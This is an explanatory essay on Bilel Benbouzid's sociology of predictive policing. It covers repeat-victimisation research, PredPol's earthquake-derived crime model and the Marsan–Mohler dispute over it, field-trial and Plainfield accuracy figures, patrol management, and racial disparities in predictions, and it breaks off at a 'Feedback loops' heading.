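# Bilel Benbouzid's sociology of AI controversies and predictive policing

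## Who is Bilel Benbouzid, and how does a sociologist study prediction machines?

Bilel Benbouzid is a French sociologist of science and technology who studies how people build, test, sell and dispute machines that make predictions. Much of his research concerns predictive policing, in which police use statistical software to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, and direct their work accordingly. He has also written on fairness in machine learning and, with Yannick Meneceur and Nathalie Smuha, on conflicts over regulating artificial intelligence (AI). He usually starts from a disagreement between specialists and uses it to find out what a machine's makers have assumed.

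### Career

Benbouzid took a degree in civil engineering in 2006 at the ENTPE, the French state's school of public works, and studied urban planning alongside it, according to *Dr. Bilel BENBOUZID*, a profile by aivancity, a French AI school where he is an affiliate professor. His first articles dealt with town planning in Lyon, including a conflict between professions there over using urban design to prevent crime.

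He wrote his doctorate on that subject and defended it in 2011 under the title *La prévention situationnelle: genèse et développement d'une science pratique* ("Situational prevention: origins and development of a practical science"). In 2013 he became a lecturer in sociology at the university of Marne-la-Vallée, east of Paris, and joined LISIS, its laboratory for the study of science, innovation and society. The university has since become part of Université Gustave Eiffel. An older notice, La Vie des idées' *Bilel Benbouzid*, lists him as co-director of INNOX, a project with French public research funding. Its members studied how modelling and computer simulation become a form of expertise that public authorities use to anticipate events. He was still at LISIS in September 2024, when he opened Université Gustave Eiffel's seminar on AI with *Thème d'ouverture : Sociologie politique de l'IA*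 (2024), a talk on the political sociology of AI.

### Situational crime prevention and the repeat victim

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the places and circumstances that make it easy, rather than by reforming offenders. Typical measures include stronger locks and neighbours watching each other's houses. The approach rests on the idea that a crime happens when an offender in a particular situation meets a vulnerable target, so changing the situation can prevent the crime. A rival school, community crime prevention, looks for both the cause and the remedy in the social organisation of the city.

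In his 2015 article *De la prévention situationnelle au predictive policing*, Benbouzid traces crime-forecasting software back to this British debate. By the late 1980s, a decade of local trials in England had won situational prevention little credit. Probation officers objected to a purely defensive approach, and police officers used to answering emergencies were hard to recruit for preventive work. The criminologist Ken Pease made progress in Kirkholt, an estate in Rochdale where the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, had commissioned a project against burglary. The project's survey showed that most burglaries there hit the same small number of households repeatedly. Police officers had not imagined that a burglar would return to the same address. Pease persuaded the local agencies to concentrate patrols, security advice and neighbourhood watch on homes that had already been burgled,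 and burglary fell sharply. Because several measures began together on one estate, it was impossible to tell which of them had worked, but the result made repeat victims a promising subject for research.

Pease and some Canadian colleagues then used police records to time the repeats. In the first month after a burglary, households that had already suffered one ran twelve times the usual risk; after that the risk dropped considerably. For a national picture Pease recruited econometricians at the University of Manchester who specialised in financial modelling. With the criminologist Graham Farrell and the sociologist Tim Hope they formed the Quantitative Criminology Group, which worked on the British Crime Survey, a large survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered. In 1992 members of the group published an article that broke the crime rate of an area into two parts:

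incidence = prevalence × concentration

Incidence is the number of crimes per household, prevalence is the share of households that suffered at least one, and concentration is the average number of crimes per victim. If burglars hit 10 households out of 100 and commit 15 burglaries, prevalence is 0.10, concentration is 1.5 and incidence is 0.15. When the group ranked areas in tenths from the safest to the most dangerous, concentration rose steeply among the most dangerous, and a fifth of the areas accounted for half of the crimes. The researchers compared this pattern with a binomial distribution, which would apply if each crime occurred independently of earlier ones. Victims in the most dangerous areas suffered far more repeat crimes than chance would produce.

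Farrell and Pease proposed two explanations for repeat burglary in 1993. A first burglary may be a "flag", a sign that the house was already an easy target and will remain one. Or it may be a "boost", meaning that the burglary itself raises the risk of another, for instance because the burglar now knows the house. Statisticians call the first explanation "risk heterogeneity" and the second "event dependence".

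Counting crimes per household does not show whether households differ in their underlying risk or whether each crime raises the risk of the next. If every household ran the same constant risk and crimes were independent, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In surveys the variance is much larger, with a great many households reporting no crimes and a few reporting many. The negative binomial distribution fits such data well, but either process can produce it. Richard Sparks, who did the pioneering British work in the 1970s, thought it far-fetched that one crime would raise the risk of another and preferred a sociological explanation based on groups at lasting risk. In 1996 the Manchester group tried to settle the matter with two linked equations, one for becoming a victim and one for going from victim to repeat victim. They found no measured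 factor that distinguished repeat victims from victims in general.

### Two readings of the same data

That inconclusive result divided the group. Pease and Farrell thought it was good enough to justify working on the boost, which had practical appeal because the police can know where and when to go if a burglary raises the risk nearby for a limited time.

Researchers at the Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science took up the idea in the early 2000s. They borrowed the Knox test from epidemiology, which checks whether events close together in space are also close together in time more often than chance would explain. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson found that a burglary raised the risk for homes within 400 metres for one to two months. This fits what burglars told interviewers, which was that they sometimes return for what they could not carry the first time and trade information about easy targets.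 With Pease, the researchers turned these results into ProMap, software meant to map future crimes. An ordinary hotspot map shows where recorded crime has been concentrated, and analysts had tended to choose its smoothing, the distance over which each crime affects the map, by how the map looked. The researchers instead based ProMap's settings on their findings, using a radius of 400 metres, a span of two months and extra weight for houses on the same side of the street. Two English police forces tried ProMap, but the researchers never found the money to develop it fully. PredPol, an American program with a very similar algorithm, became an international success.

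Hope focused on the non-victims in the same distribution. Most people in a crime survey report no crime, and most victims go back to being non-victims. Hope and the econometrician Alan Trickett used the 1996 equations to simulate people whose chance of a first crime was 0.005, 0.4 or 1. Their chance of a further crime was 0.22, 0.4 and 0.60 respectively. Hope and Trickett interpreted this as a general drift towards immunity, since even people certain to suffer a first crime escape a second four times in ten. But the figures could equally support the boost explanation, since the chance for the lowest-risk group rises more than fortyfold, from 0.005 to 0.22.

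Hope explained immunity in social terms. Households with money and trusted neighbours buy alarms, fortify their homes and run watch schemes. They share the resulting security among themselves, like members of a club, while others go without. On this view, a policy that addresses only short-term risk overlooks how some people's safety depends partly on the exclusion of others, and it might even deepen that exclusion.

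Later work gave each side some support. In 2011 Johnson and the mathematician Ashley Pitcher simulated burglars as software agents moving among houses. Lasting differences between houses did not by themselves produce the clusters seen in real data, but models with a boost offered a plausible explanation. This is better evidence for the boost than anything from the 1990s, though it holds only for the models they specified, and a 1998 analysis of American survey data that followed the same people over time had found evidence against the boost. Hope worked with the statistician Paul Norris to sort survey respondents into hidden classes by their pattern of victimisation. One class, made up of nearly immune people, accounted for 80% of the population but suffered only 20% of the crimes. The two findings are compatible, because burglary can be contagious for a few weeks while long-run safety depends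 on other things. In that case, the choice between Pease and Hope depends largely on what prevention is meant to achieve.

### Controversy analysis

Benbouzid traces this history using controversy analysis, a method in the sociology of science for studying a technology through the disputes in which its makers and critics must spell out their assumptions. Users of the finished software see a map but not the assumptions behind it. While specialists are still arguing, they have to explain why they chose one distribution over another, or what they think a burglar does next. The method also requires symmetry, which means the sociologist examines both camps in the same way and does not begin by deciding who is right.

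Benbouzid systematically read the reports and articles on repeat victimisation, then questioned the two protagonists. He interviewed Hope at length in Vilnius in 2011 and in Prague in 2014, and Hope also wrote him an eight-page account of his career. He never met Pease, but they exchanged many emails between 2010 and 2014. He found that the two sides confronted each other without dialogue. Pease and his colleagues knew Hope's criticism but set it aside as too remote from their main business of developing new ways to reduce crime. Benbouzid concludes that the officials who carry out prevention policy should be told what the experts disagree about, and that public policy should start from those disagreements.

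Benbouzid declines to say whether predictive policing works. He also treats Pease and Hope less symmetrically towards the end of the article, where he ties Pease's hypotheses to a minimal and short-term idea of public action and Hope's to solidarity, and accuses the promoters of situational prevention of protecting their speciality from debate. This does not undermine the case for publicity, which does not depend on Hope being right.

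### Making a dispute where none exists

Controversy analysis requires a controversy, and Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns made an influential argument in 2013 that algorithms leave no room for one. In their account of what they call algorithmic governmentality, a law states its rule in words, so people can obey it, break it or contest it in court, whereas machine learning draws its norms from records of what people already do. Defenders of a discriminatory outcome can therefore reply that the algorithm merely registered discrimination already present in society. Rouvroy and Berns call this a "tyranny of the real". On their account, critics can still object that the calculation reinforces existing injustice, but they have no way to contest the calculation itself.

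In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* (2019), Benbouzid takes seriously the argument that people have lost all critical sense towards algorithms, because it would leave a sociologist who studies their criticisms and disputes with nothing to study. He objects that this view leaves both the public and sociologists powerless, and he proposes that researchers design "critical tests". He borrows from the anthropologist Tim Ingold the idea of learning about a thing by handling it. PredPol kept its code secret, so between 2013 and 2017 he worked with the French seismologist whose published method its founders had adapted, and asked him to try that method on public crime data. The resulting disagreement between the seismologist and one of PredPol's mathematicians gave Benbouzid a controversy to analyse.

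The reply refutes the strong claim that calculation is beyond criticism, since two experts with the same kind of model and the same city's data can disagree about the model's value, and an outsider can follow their reasons. It is weaker as an account of ordinary people's power. The test required open data, a published algorithm related to the secret one, and a physicist willing to spend two or three weeks on it. A resident of a heavily patrolled street has none of these. Rouvroy and Berns could accept the whole episode and still maintain that the people the software affects have no such means.

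Criticism also comes from outside the laboratory. Benbouzid (2018), in *La police prédictive aux Etats-Unis dans la science, l'administration et le droit*, followed predictive policing through statistical physics, public administration and case law, and found that people in each field judge it by their own standards.

### The history of AI behind the work

*Neurons spike back* (2018), by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, describes the history of machines that learn from records as a rivalry between symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules written by people, and connectionist AI, which uses neural networks to learn patterns from examples. Benbouzid and Cardon edited the issue of the journal *Réseaux* in which the article appeared.

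The three authors combined interviews with French computer scientists and counts of citations in the Web of Science, a database of research publications. Their timeline compares citations to 106,278 connectionist and 65,522 symbolic publications. Connectionist work leads in the era of cybernetics, the post-war study of self-regulating machines. Symbolic work dominates from the early 1960s until connectionist work regains the lead in the mid-1990s. The other main figure is a network of the hundred authors cited most in papers on "artificial intelligence", who fall into two clusters that match the two camps. The network is firmer evidence than the timeline, which depends on the search terms that define each camp, because the researchers collected the network's papers with a single neutral phrase.

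Cardon and colleagues describe the change as a move to "inductive machines". In the older design, people supply data and rules, and the machine computes results. In an inductive machine, people supply data and examples of the desired results, and the machine produces the rules. Cardon and colleagues insist that this takes labour, because researchers had to build the architectures, prepare the data and defend the approach against colleagues who mocked it. In 2012 a neural network outperformed the other entries in an image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points, and specialists who had spent years refining hand-made features had to explain why.

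The rivalry between connectionist and symbolic AI has since softened. *Connectionism and symbolism* (2025), a notice from the Lille laboratory CRIStAL, presented the two approaches as destined to work together. In 2026 the leading systems are neural networks that can use symbolic tools, such as proof checkers, for exact reasoning.

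## Can a model of earthquakes predict crime?

In 2010 the entrepreneurs Caleb Baskin and Ryan Coonerty approached two researchers in California about turning their work on crime into a business. George Mohler was an applied mathematician, and Jeffrey Brantingham was an archaeologist whose parents had pioneered the geography of crime. Their start-up, PredPol, raised $1.3 million in 2012 and another $2.4 million in 2014. It sold police forces an online map marking the small squares where crime was most likely, under the slogan "More Than a Hotspot Tool".

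Benbouzid (2016), in *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, attributes PredPol's success mainly to marketing. At launch, the company offered police departments a 60% discount if they agreed to promote the product. Its publicity compared crimes to earthquakes because in both cases the first is hard to predict but repeats are easier. Criminologists had studied repeat victimisation since the 1980s, but the comparison gave the idea the authority of a hard science. Zach Friend, who ran the company's media strategy, told an interviewer that it sounded like fiction but was "more like science fact", according to e-flux's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*.

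The slogan implies that PredPol's forecasts are better than a hotspot map. That depends on what the earthquake model adds to such a map.

### Background rate and triggering

PredPol's founders drew on a 2008 article in *Science* by David Marsan, a seismologist at the University of Savoie in Chambéry, and his colleague Lengliné. It dealt with how earthquakes set off aftershocks, which set off aftershocks of their own. The mathematical tool is a self-exciting point process, a statistical model in which each event raises, for a time, the chance of further events nearby. Benbouzid gives the formula as:

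λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ, Mᵢ)

Here λ is the risk at place (x, y) and time t, measured as the expected number of events per unit of area and time. The background rate μ is the part of a place's risk that does not change with time. The function g is the triggering effect, the extra risk that an earlier event i adds, depending on how far away it was, how long ago it happened and its magnitude Mᵢ. The model adds up the effects of all earlier events, which keeps the computation manageable. In the British debate on burglary, μ corresponds to the "flag" and g to the "boost". If g is zero, only the background rate remains, and the model amounts to a hotspot map.

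Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used a simpler version for each square n of a grid, with no magnitude and no spread into neighbouring squares:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

In this version θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers, and ω is the rate at which the extra risk fades. Suppose θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary then adds 0.01 expected burglaries per day to its square at first, half as much after a week, and 0.1 in total. Over a long period θ is also the share of all crimes that earlier crimes triggered, here one in ten.

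No one can observe which burglary triggered which, so researchers estimate the two parts together using expectation-maximisation. The program starts with guessed values for μ, θ and ω and computes the probabilities that each crime came from the background or was triggered by each earlier crime. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate the three values, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Marsan's own method does not fix the shape of g in advance, so the data determine how the extra risk fades with distance and time.

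### Marsan's test on Chicago burglaries

For Benbouzid's test, Marsan ran his own algorithm on Chicago's open burglary data and sent his analysis to Mohler in September 2015. In his best model, 1.7% of burglaries were triggered by earlier ones, and the rest were due to the lasting risk of places. Marsan doubted that a model with so little triggering could do better than a smoothed hotspot map.

Marsan was more concerned about stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the events stays the same over time. Burglaries in 2015 followed a different pattern in time and space from those in 2014. He measured how the average distance between two events changed with the number of events between them in the sequence. For earthquakes, the distance grew steadily with that number. For burglaries, he saw no clear trend, and the average distance differed from one year to the next. Earthquakes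 do not react to forecasts, but Marsan suggested that burglars might have changed their methods, perhaps in response to patrols that used prediction software.

A test on one city and one type of crime, using a substitute model, is enough to refute the idea that triggering adds much to every hotspot map. It cannot show how well PredPol's own software worked in Los Angeles or for car theft. Marsan accordingly limited his doubts to "the dataset analyzed" in the English text of his note that Benbouzid published in 2016, but the translation in the 2019 article omits this qualification.

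The 2019 article also describes the Chicago data as the same data PredPol's researchers had used in one of their publications, but the crimes are different. According to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), Mohler's Chicago study covered 78,852 violent crimes between 2007 and 2012. He used robberies, assaults and similar offences to forecast homicide, and found that a model with both background and triggering outperformed models with only one of them. Benslimane (2014) ran simulations in *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité* and concluded that Mohler's result was not convincing.

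### Mohler's reply

Mohler answered Marsan in a long, courteous email. He wrote that the share of crimes triggered by earlier ones ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the city and type of crime. Marsan's figure of 17 in 1,000 is near the bottom of that range. Mohler also suspected overfitting, since Marsan's model appeared to have more than 30 parameters and might have matched accidental features of the data. He agreed that non-stationarity was important and pointed out that his 2011 paper had let the background rate vary with time.

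Overfitting could explain why Marsan's model would forecast poorly, but it is no particular reason to think that the true triggering share was larger. Mohler also accepted that a proper test on data not used to fit the model might favour a simpler one. For Chicago burglary, that could be a hotspot map.

The time-varying background only partly answers Marsan's other objection. Benbouzid writes it as v(t)μ(x, y), so a single factor v(t) raises or lowers the background risk everywhere by the same proportion. This can represent a quiet winter, but not burglars moving from one neighbourhood to another. It also doesn't cover changes in the triggering itself, which Marsan thought might have changed between the two years. In practice, frequent updating reduces the problem. In field trials between 2011 and 2013, the software re-estimated the model every morning from the previous 365 days of crime.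 A hotspot map relies just as heavily on past crimes, so non-stationarity affects it too.

Other studies support Mohler's point that estimates vary, and suggest why. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) reports two models of 2,892 burglaries from one year. The estimate of triggering was lower in the model that included more information about neighbourhoods. A model that lacks the information to explain why some streets are always riskier can wrongly count their repeated burglaries as triggering.

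*Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports strong self-influence in 414,073 Chicago burglaries since 2001, in apparent contrast to Marsan's 1.7%. But its units are 22 police districts, each much larger than the few streets a burglar might revisit, and over two decades a slow rise or fall in a district's burglary rate can resemble triggering. In *Network Estimation from Point Process Data* (2018), a model with memory, estimated on Chicago burglaries from 2004 to 2010, fitted the burglaries of 2010 to 2017 considerably better than a model with a constant rate for each area. However, a constant rate is a weak baseline, since police can update a hotspot map every week.

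### Accuracy and precision

Benbouzid is less interested in who was right about Chicago than in why the same weaknesses discouraged Marsan but did not trouble Mohler. He explains the difference using the historian of science Lorraine Daston's distinction between accuracy and precision. Accuracy is how well a model fits the world, while precision is how clear and sharp its results are, whether or not they fit. In Benbouzid's account, Marsan judged the algorithm by its accuracy and PredPol's developers by its precision.

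Marsan uses the method to separate independent earthquakes from aftershocks, and he wants to know the shape of g because it gives clues about how one earthquake sets off another. He said he would have responded to the change between 2014 and 2015 by asking the Chicago police whether they had changed their habits or their way of counting. He thought a statistician hired to produce the best possible model would instead keep making it more flexible until it worked.

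PredPol's developers relied on a type of lift curve, a graph of the share of crimes a method captures as police flag more squares on the map. In their 2011 paper, their model's curve was above that of ProMap, the British program with a similar algorithm. They didn't need to understand triggering as long as it helped them capture more crimes.

The contrast in aims is convincing, but Daston's terms do not quite fit it. A lift curve counts crimes that happened in the places a model flagged, so it too measures fit to the world. PredPol could have produced sharp red squares and still done badly on this test. Marsan's own distinction between understanding a process and predicting its outcomes describes the disagreement better. It also shows a gap in his criticism. He inferred from the small triggering share that the model would not outperform a hotspot map but, as Benbouzid notes, he drew no lift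 curve. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014), a review of the field, takes the opposite view, that self-exciting models had outperformed hotspot maps on burglary data from Los Angeles.

### The field trials

The best evidence on whether the model worked in practice comes from tests that Mohler and colleagues ran with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In "silent" tests, the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose twenty squares of 150 by 150 metres per 12-hour shift. Officers did not see the predictions, so patrols could not affect the result. The tests ran for 58 days in two Kent divisions. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm made predictions on 117 days and the analyst on a different 117. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares.

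| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day hotspot map | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts, and all three differences were statistically significant. It also clearly beat the seven-day hotspot maps, while the analysts did about as well as those maps.

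This does not establish that triggering gave the algorithm its advantage, much of which may have come from the background rate. The Los Angeles analysts followed recent clusters of crime, whereas the algorithm drew on a full year of data and kept returning to the same places. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's squares were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. A hotspot map covering a whole year could also supply the background rate, but the silent tests included no such map. PredPol's model could therefore have outperformed the analysts even if Marsan is right about triggering.

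The researchers then tested, over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, whether the predictions reduced crime. Each day, after both maps were ready, a random draw decided which one officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew about the difference. Officers were told to spend any free time in the marked squares.

Mohler and colleagues related the number of crimes each day to the minutes that officers spent in the squares. On days with the algorithm's map, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes in the division (standard error 0.43). On days with the analyst's map, it was associated with 0.47 fewer (standard error 0.51), which was not statistically significant. At average patrol levels, the algorithm's result is equivalent to 4.3 fewer crimes per week, or 7.4% of the 58 that the researchers estimated for a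 week without such patrols.

The 7.4% thus compares patrols in the algorithm's squares with no directed patrols. The trial did not show a significant difference between patrols based on the algorithm's maps and those based on the analysts' maps. Their estimated effects differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67 if the estimates are independent, so chance could easily account for the gap. In the Foothill division, where each map was in use for 62 days, there were 346 crimes of the targeted types on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days. A modest benefit would be hard to detect in so few days, but these totals provide no evidence of one. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, mistakenly presents the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps, and rates the programme "Promising".

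The patrol minutes are also difficult to interpret because the random draw determined which map officers used but not how long they patrolled. On a day with many crimes, officers answer more calls and have less time for the squares. Patrol time would then fall as crime rose, even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Benbouzid objects instead that the trial was a one-off, closer to the company's marketing than to the standing programme in which seismologists test earthquake forecasts. The cities that bought PredPol did not routinely run such experiments. He adds that the trial measured only short-term effects and did not compare the reductions with long-term crime trends. The lack of repetition is a weakness, particularly since Mohler and Brantingham had founded the company and three of the other five authors sat on its board of advisers. The objection about trends is weaker, because the map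 changed at random from day to day and a general rise or fall in crime would have affected both kinds of day alike. But the trial cannot show whether any reduction would last.

### An independent check in Plainfield

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports an independent test of predictions that PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Plainfield's police had bought the software but hardly ever used it to direct patrols, which made the city an accidental silent test. The reporters excluded the few squares that officers had visited and compared the remaining 23,631 predictions, made between February and December 2018, with reported crimes. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted square during the predicted shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, the reporters enlarged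 the squares from about 500 feet across to 600.

Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. For burglary, the success rate was 0.1%. The Markup's accompanying article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reported that the software was right less than 1% of the time.

That percentage depends heavily on how rare crime is and how many squares the software marks. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types. If each had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would still have been only 1.4%. Larger squares would have raised it without any improvement in the model. The algorithm's developers counted its silent test in Southwest Los Angeles as a success. By the same measure, that test had a success rate of roughly 1%, with 46 crimes in up to 4,680 squares.

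The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative. In Plainfield it was 34 out of 336, or 10%, which is close to the best result in Kent, although the number and size of the squares differed. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but gave no figures for random squares or for an ordinary hotspot map. An officer sent to a marked square in Plainfield would almost never have found the predicted crime, but the data don't show whether the software was more than a hotspot tool.

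### Predictions with few consequences

Benbouzid concludes more broadly from the dispute that the robustness of a prediction is "inversely proportional to its practical consequences". Seismologists predicted an earthquake at Parkfield, California, for 1988, but it came in 2004. A false alarm can mean evacuating a city unnecessarily, and a missed earthquake can kill people, as at L'Aquila in Italy in 2009. Researchers who may have to answer for such outcomes learn to be cautious. A wrong crime forecast only sends a patrol car to a quiet street for twenty minutes, and the police need to change little about how they work. According to Benbouzid, this is why PredPol could so casually claim to predict crime and sell that claim so successfully.

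He uses "robustness" to mean how firmly a prediction holds up among the people and institutions that use it, rather than how often it comes true. The argument is a persuasive explanation of why police demanded less proof than seismologists do. It is less convincing as a general law, because it rests on two cases and weather forecasting is an obvious exception, since people accept storm warnings that require whole coastal towns to evacuate. He also considers mainly the consequences for police organisation, but a patrol may matter much more to people who live in a marked square.

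His 2018 paper on predictive policing in science, administration and law takes the comparison with seismology further, drawing on his French article *Des crimes et des séismes*, published in *Réseaux*. There Benbouzid likens PredPol to earthquake early warning, in which instruments detect the first waves and automatically stop a high-speed train. Such a system responds to an earthquake that has already begun rather than forecasting one. PredPol similarly turns recent events into an immediate instruction, whereas Marsan wants forecasts that people can discuss before deciding what to do. The analogy works for the triggering part of the model, which responds to recent crimes, but less well for the background rate, which reflects a year of crimes and kept most of the squares in Southwest in the same place from one day to the next.

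### An element of divination

The 2019 article ends by comparing predictive policing with divination. Sean Malinowski, the first Los Angeles police captain to experiment with PredPol and later a co-author of the field trials, told Benbouzid in 2013, "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control." If a patrol visits a square and no crime occurs, the police can credit the patrol, so they never see a prediction fail.

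Benbouzid connects this with anthropologist Joel Robbins's distinction between judging actions by their results and judging them by whether they follow the right rule. Robbins argues that people turn to rules when they cannot foresee the results of their actions, and he uses this to explain the appeal of evangelical Christianity. In Benbouzid's view, police leaders similarly ask the machine "What must I do?" rather than which course of action would turn out best, and they entrust the future to it much as believers entrust it to God.

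The problem behind Malinowski's remark is real, and it is why the Markup reporters excluded every square that officers had visited. But silent tests avoid it, and in them most crimes occurred outside the marked squares. A commander can also follow a rule because of the results it is supposed to bring, as a doctor follows a treatment protocol without being able to tell which patients would have recovered anyway. The comparison with divination fits best where a department uses the software every day and never tests it.

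It also assumes more faith than some officers had. Elgin, Illinois, used the software and then gave it up. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers there "routinely question the prediction method". The Markup reports that many of them believed their own training and experience led them to similar predictions.

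## How do prediction machines distribute policing, and what would make them fair?

In *To predict and to manage. Predictive policing in the United States* (2019), Benbouzid argues that governments use forecasting software both to predict when and where crime will occur and to regulate police work. A police department may therefore find the software useful even if its forecasts are no better than a hotspot map. Software that directs officers' time also affects which neighbourhoods they protect and which they watch, so its fairness matters as well as its accuracy.

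### From CompStat to patrol "dosage"

In his 2018 paper, Benbouzid traces the management side of predictive policing to CompStat, a system the New York police introduced in the 1990s under William Bratton. It made officers at every level answer for crime figures and ranked them by results. Bratton, who later ran the Los Angeles police, asked "What is predictive policing if not Compstat?" and saw prediction as the next stage.

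Crime figures gave managers little direct control over officers they could not see, and some officers falsified the figures to escape the pressure. Managers therefore also set quotas for activities they could count. In New York these included "stop and frisk", in which officers stop people in the street and pat them down for weapons. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the city's use of the practice was unconstitutional, and stops fell by 97% between 2011 and 2016. According to Benbouzid, police managers had lost their main way of controlling officers, and prediction software offered them another.

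PredPol's version of this instrument was "dosage", the company's term for a measure of patrol time. The company's research suggested that patrols needed to spend only about 5% of their working time in the marked squares. The software combined the map with GPS data from police cars. A square stayed red until a patrol entered it, turned blue after the first visits and became green once officers had spent the advised time there. A supervisor could check on a screen whether officers were doing preventive work.

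Malinowski, the Los Angeles police captain, described how this system developed at a police conference in 2015. Officers at first logged their own time. He thought their logs were fairly reliable unless commanders threatened them, which would lead them to exaggerate. Later they pressed a button in the car, and then the department switched to automatic tracking. The trackers also counted patrol cars waiting at a traffic light inside a square, and Malinowski thought those cars might deter offenders too. He put the best dose at 70 to 100 hours a week, with diminishing returns beyond that.

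A target for minutes is still a kind of quota, but officers can meet it without stopping anyone, which makes a considerable difference to residents. The New York ruling may help explain why police chiefs bought the software, but not why PredPol's founders developed it, since they were already testing it in Los Angeles in 2011.

Benbouzid's account is stronger on what the software allowed managers to do than on whether they controlled patrols in this way. The Los Angeles police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations but more than an hour at some (cited in The Markup, 2021). In Plainfield, officers responded to fewer than 2% of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete.

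### Putting a value on prevention

Managers also have to decide which crimes matter most. PredPol offered departments a standard formula for return on investment:

return = (gains − costs) / costs

The gains were the costs of the crimes that patrols had prevented, estimated with figures from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If patrols cost $100,000 and prevented crimes that would have cost $250,000, the return would be 1.5. The calculation depends on knowing how many crimes the patrols prevented, which was the hardest thing to establish in PredPol's own field trials.

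PredPol's main competitor, HunchLab, gave departments four ways to weight crimes. They could choose the weights themselves, use each crime's monetary cost, follow the sentencing guidelines or ask local people to decide. Jeremy Heffner, a data scientist at HunchLab, told Benbouzid in 2016 that cost estimates existed only for major crimes and that sentencing guidelines gave drug offences more weight than the harm they caused justified. HunchLab favoured public involvement, and one department had agreed to try it.

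Benbouzid sees two ideas of policing in these products. PredPol treated the police as a business producing security, while HunchLab left room for the public to decide what the police should produce. The comparison shows that someone has to make a political choice before the software can rank two places. Only one department had agreed to a test, so we can't conclude that HunchLab's customers gave residents that choice.

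### Victims missing from the data

Benbouzid argued in his 2016 essay that the main ethical problem with PredPol was that it excluded some people from police protection, rather than police discrimination. The software learned more from victims' complaints than from arrests. Some victims do not complain, because they have had bad experiences with the police or think the police cannot help. The crimes they suffer do not enter the data, so patrols go elsewhere.

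Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, but victims report 60% of them in the first and 30% in the second. Police records then show 60 burglaries in the first district and 30 in the second, so the first appears twice as dangerous. The difference in patrols could be even larger, because PredPol marked only the squares with the highest estimated risk, and the second district might have none.

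Dividing each figure by the reporting rate would give the true total of 100 in both districts. Benbouzid points to researchers in Boston who made a similar adjustment to residents' reports of problems such as graffiti and potholes, and he criticises PredPol for not making one. For crime, the adjustment would require victim surveys large enough to estimate reporting rates in individual neighbourhoods.

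Police officers can also keep crimes out of the data. La Quadrature du Net's *La police prédictive en France* (2024), a report by a French digital rights group, describes how pressure to improve crime figures led French officers to refuse complaints or reclassify offences. The management methods that preceded predictive policing may therefore have distorted the records it relies on.

Benbouzid's mechanism is sound, but we can't tell from it which neighbourhoods lose protection. He expected the software to neglect people who are little involved in their neighbourhood. American survey data suggest a different pattern. According to federal figures cited in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), White victims are less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those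 earning $25,000 or less. On these averages, gaps in reporting would draw patrols towards poorer neighbourhoods. Some people there may still avoid the police, but national averages don't show how many.

### Evidence of unequal targeting

The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo examined where PredPol's predictions fell. They found millions of predictions on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million that the company had produced for 38 American police forces between 2018 and 2021. They compared these with census data for "block groups", areas with about 600 to 3,000 residents.

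In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, White residents were overrepresented in the least-targeted areas. In 27, low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas. But The Markup lists ten jurisdictions that did not follow this pattern, and the typical correlation between an area's predictions and its racial make-up was weak: 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents.

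These figures show unequal targeting but not its cause. The reporters had no independent measure of how much crime each area suffered, so some of the difference may reflect real differences in risk. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The reporters also found that arrest rates in the predicted places were about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

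PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity. In a 2018 study they estimated that their algorithm, if used in Indianapolis, would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for neighbourhoods with the most victims.

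Benbouzid was therefore too quick to set discrimination aside. His argument about exclusion could also be right, because a neighbourhood can receive many patrols for the crimes its residents report and little help with crimes that go unreported.

### Feedback loops

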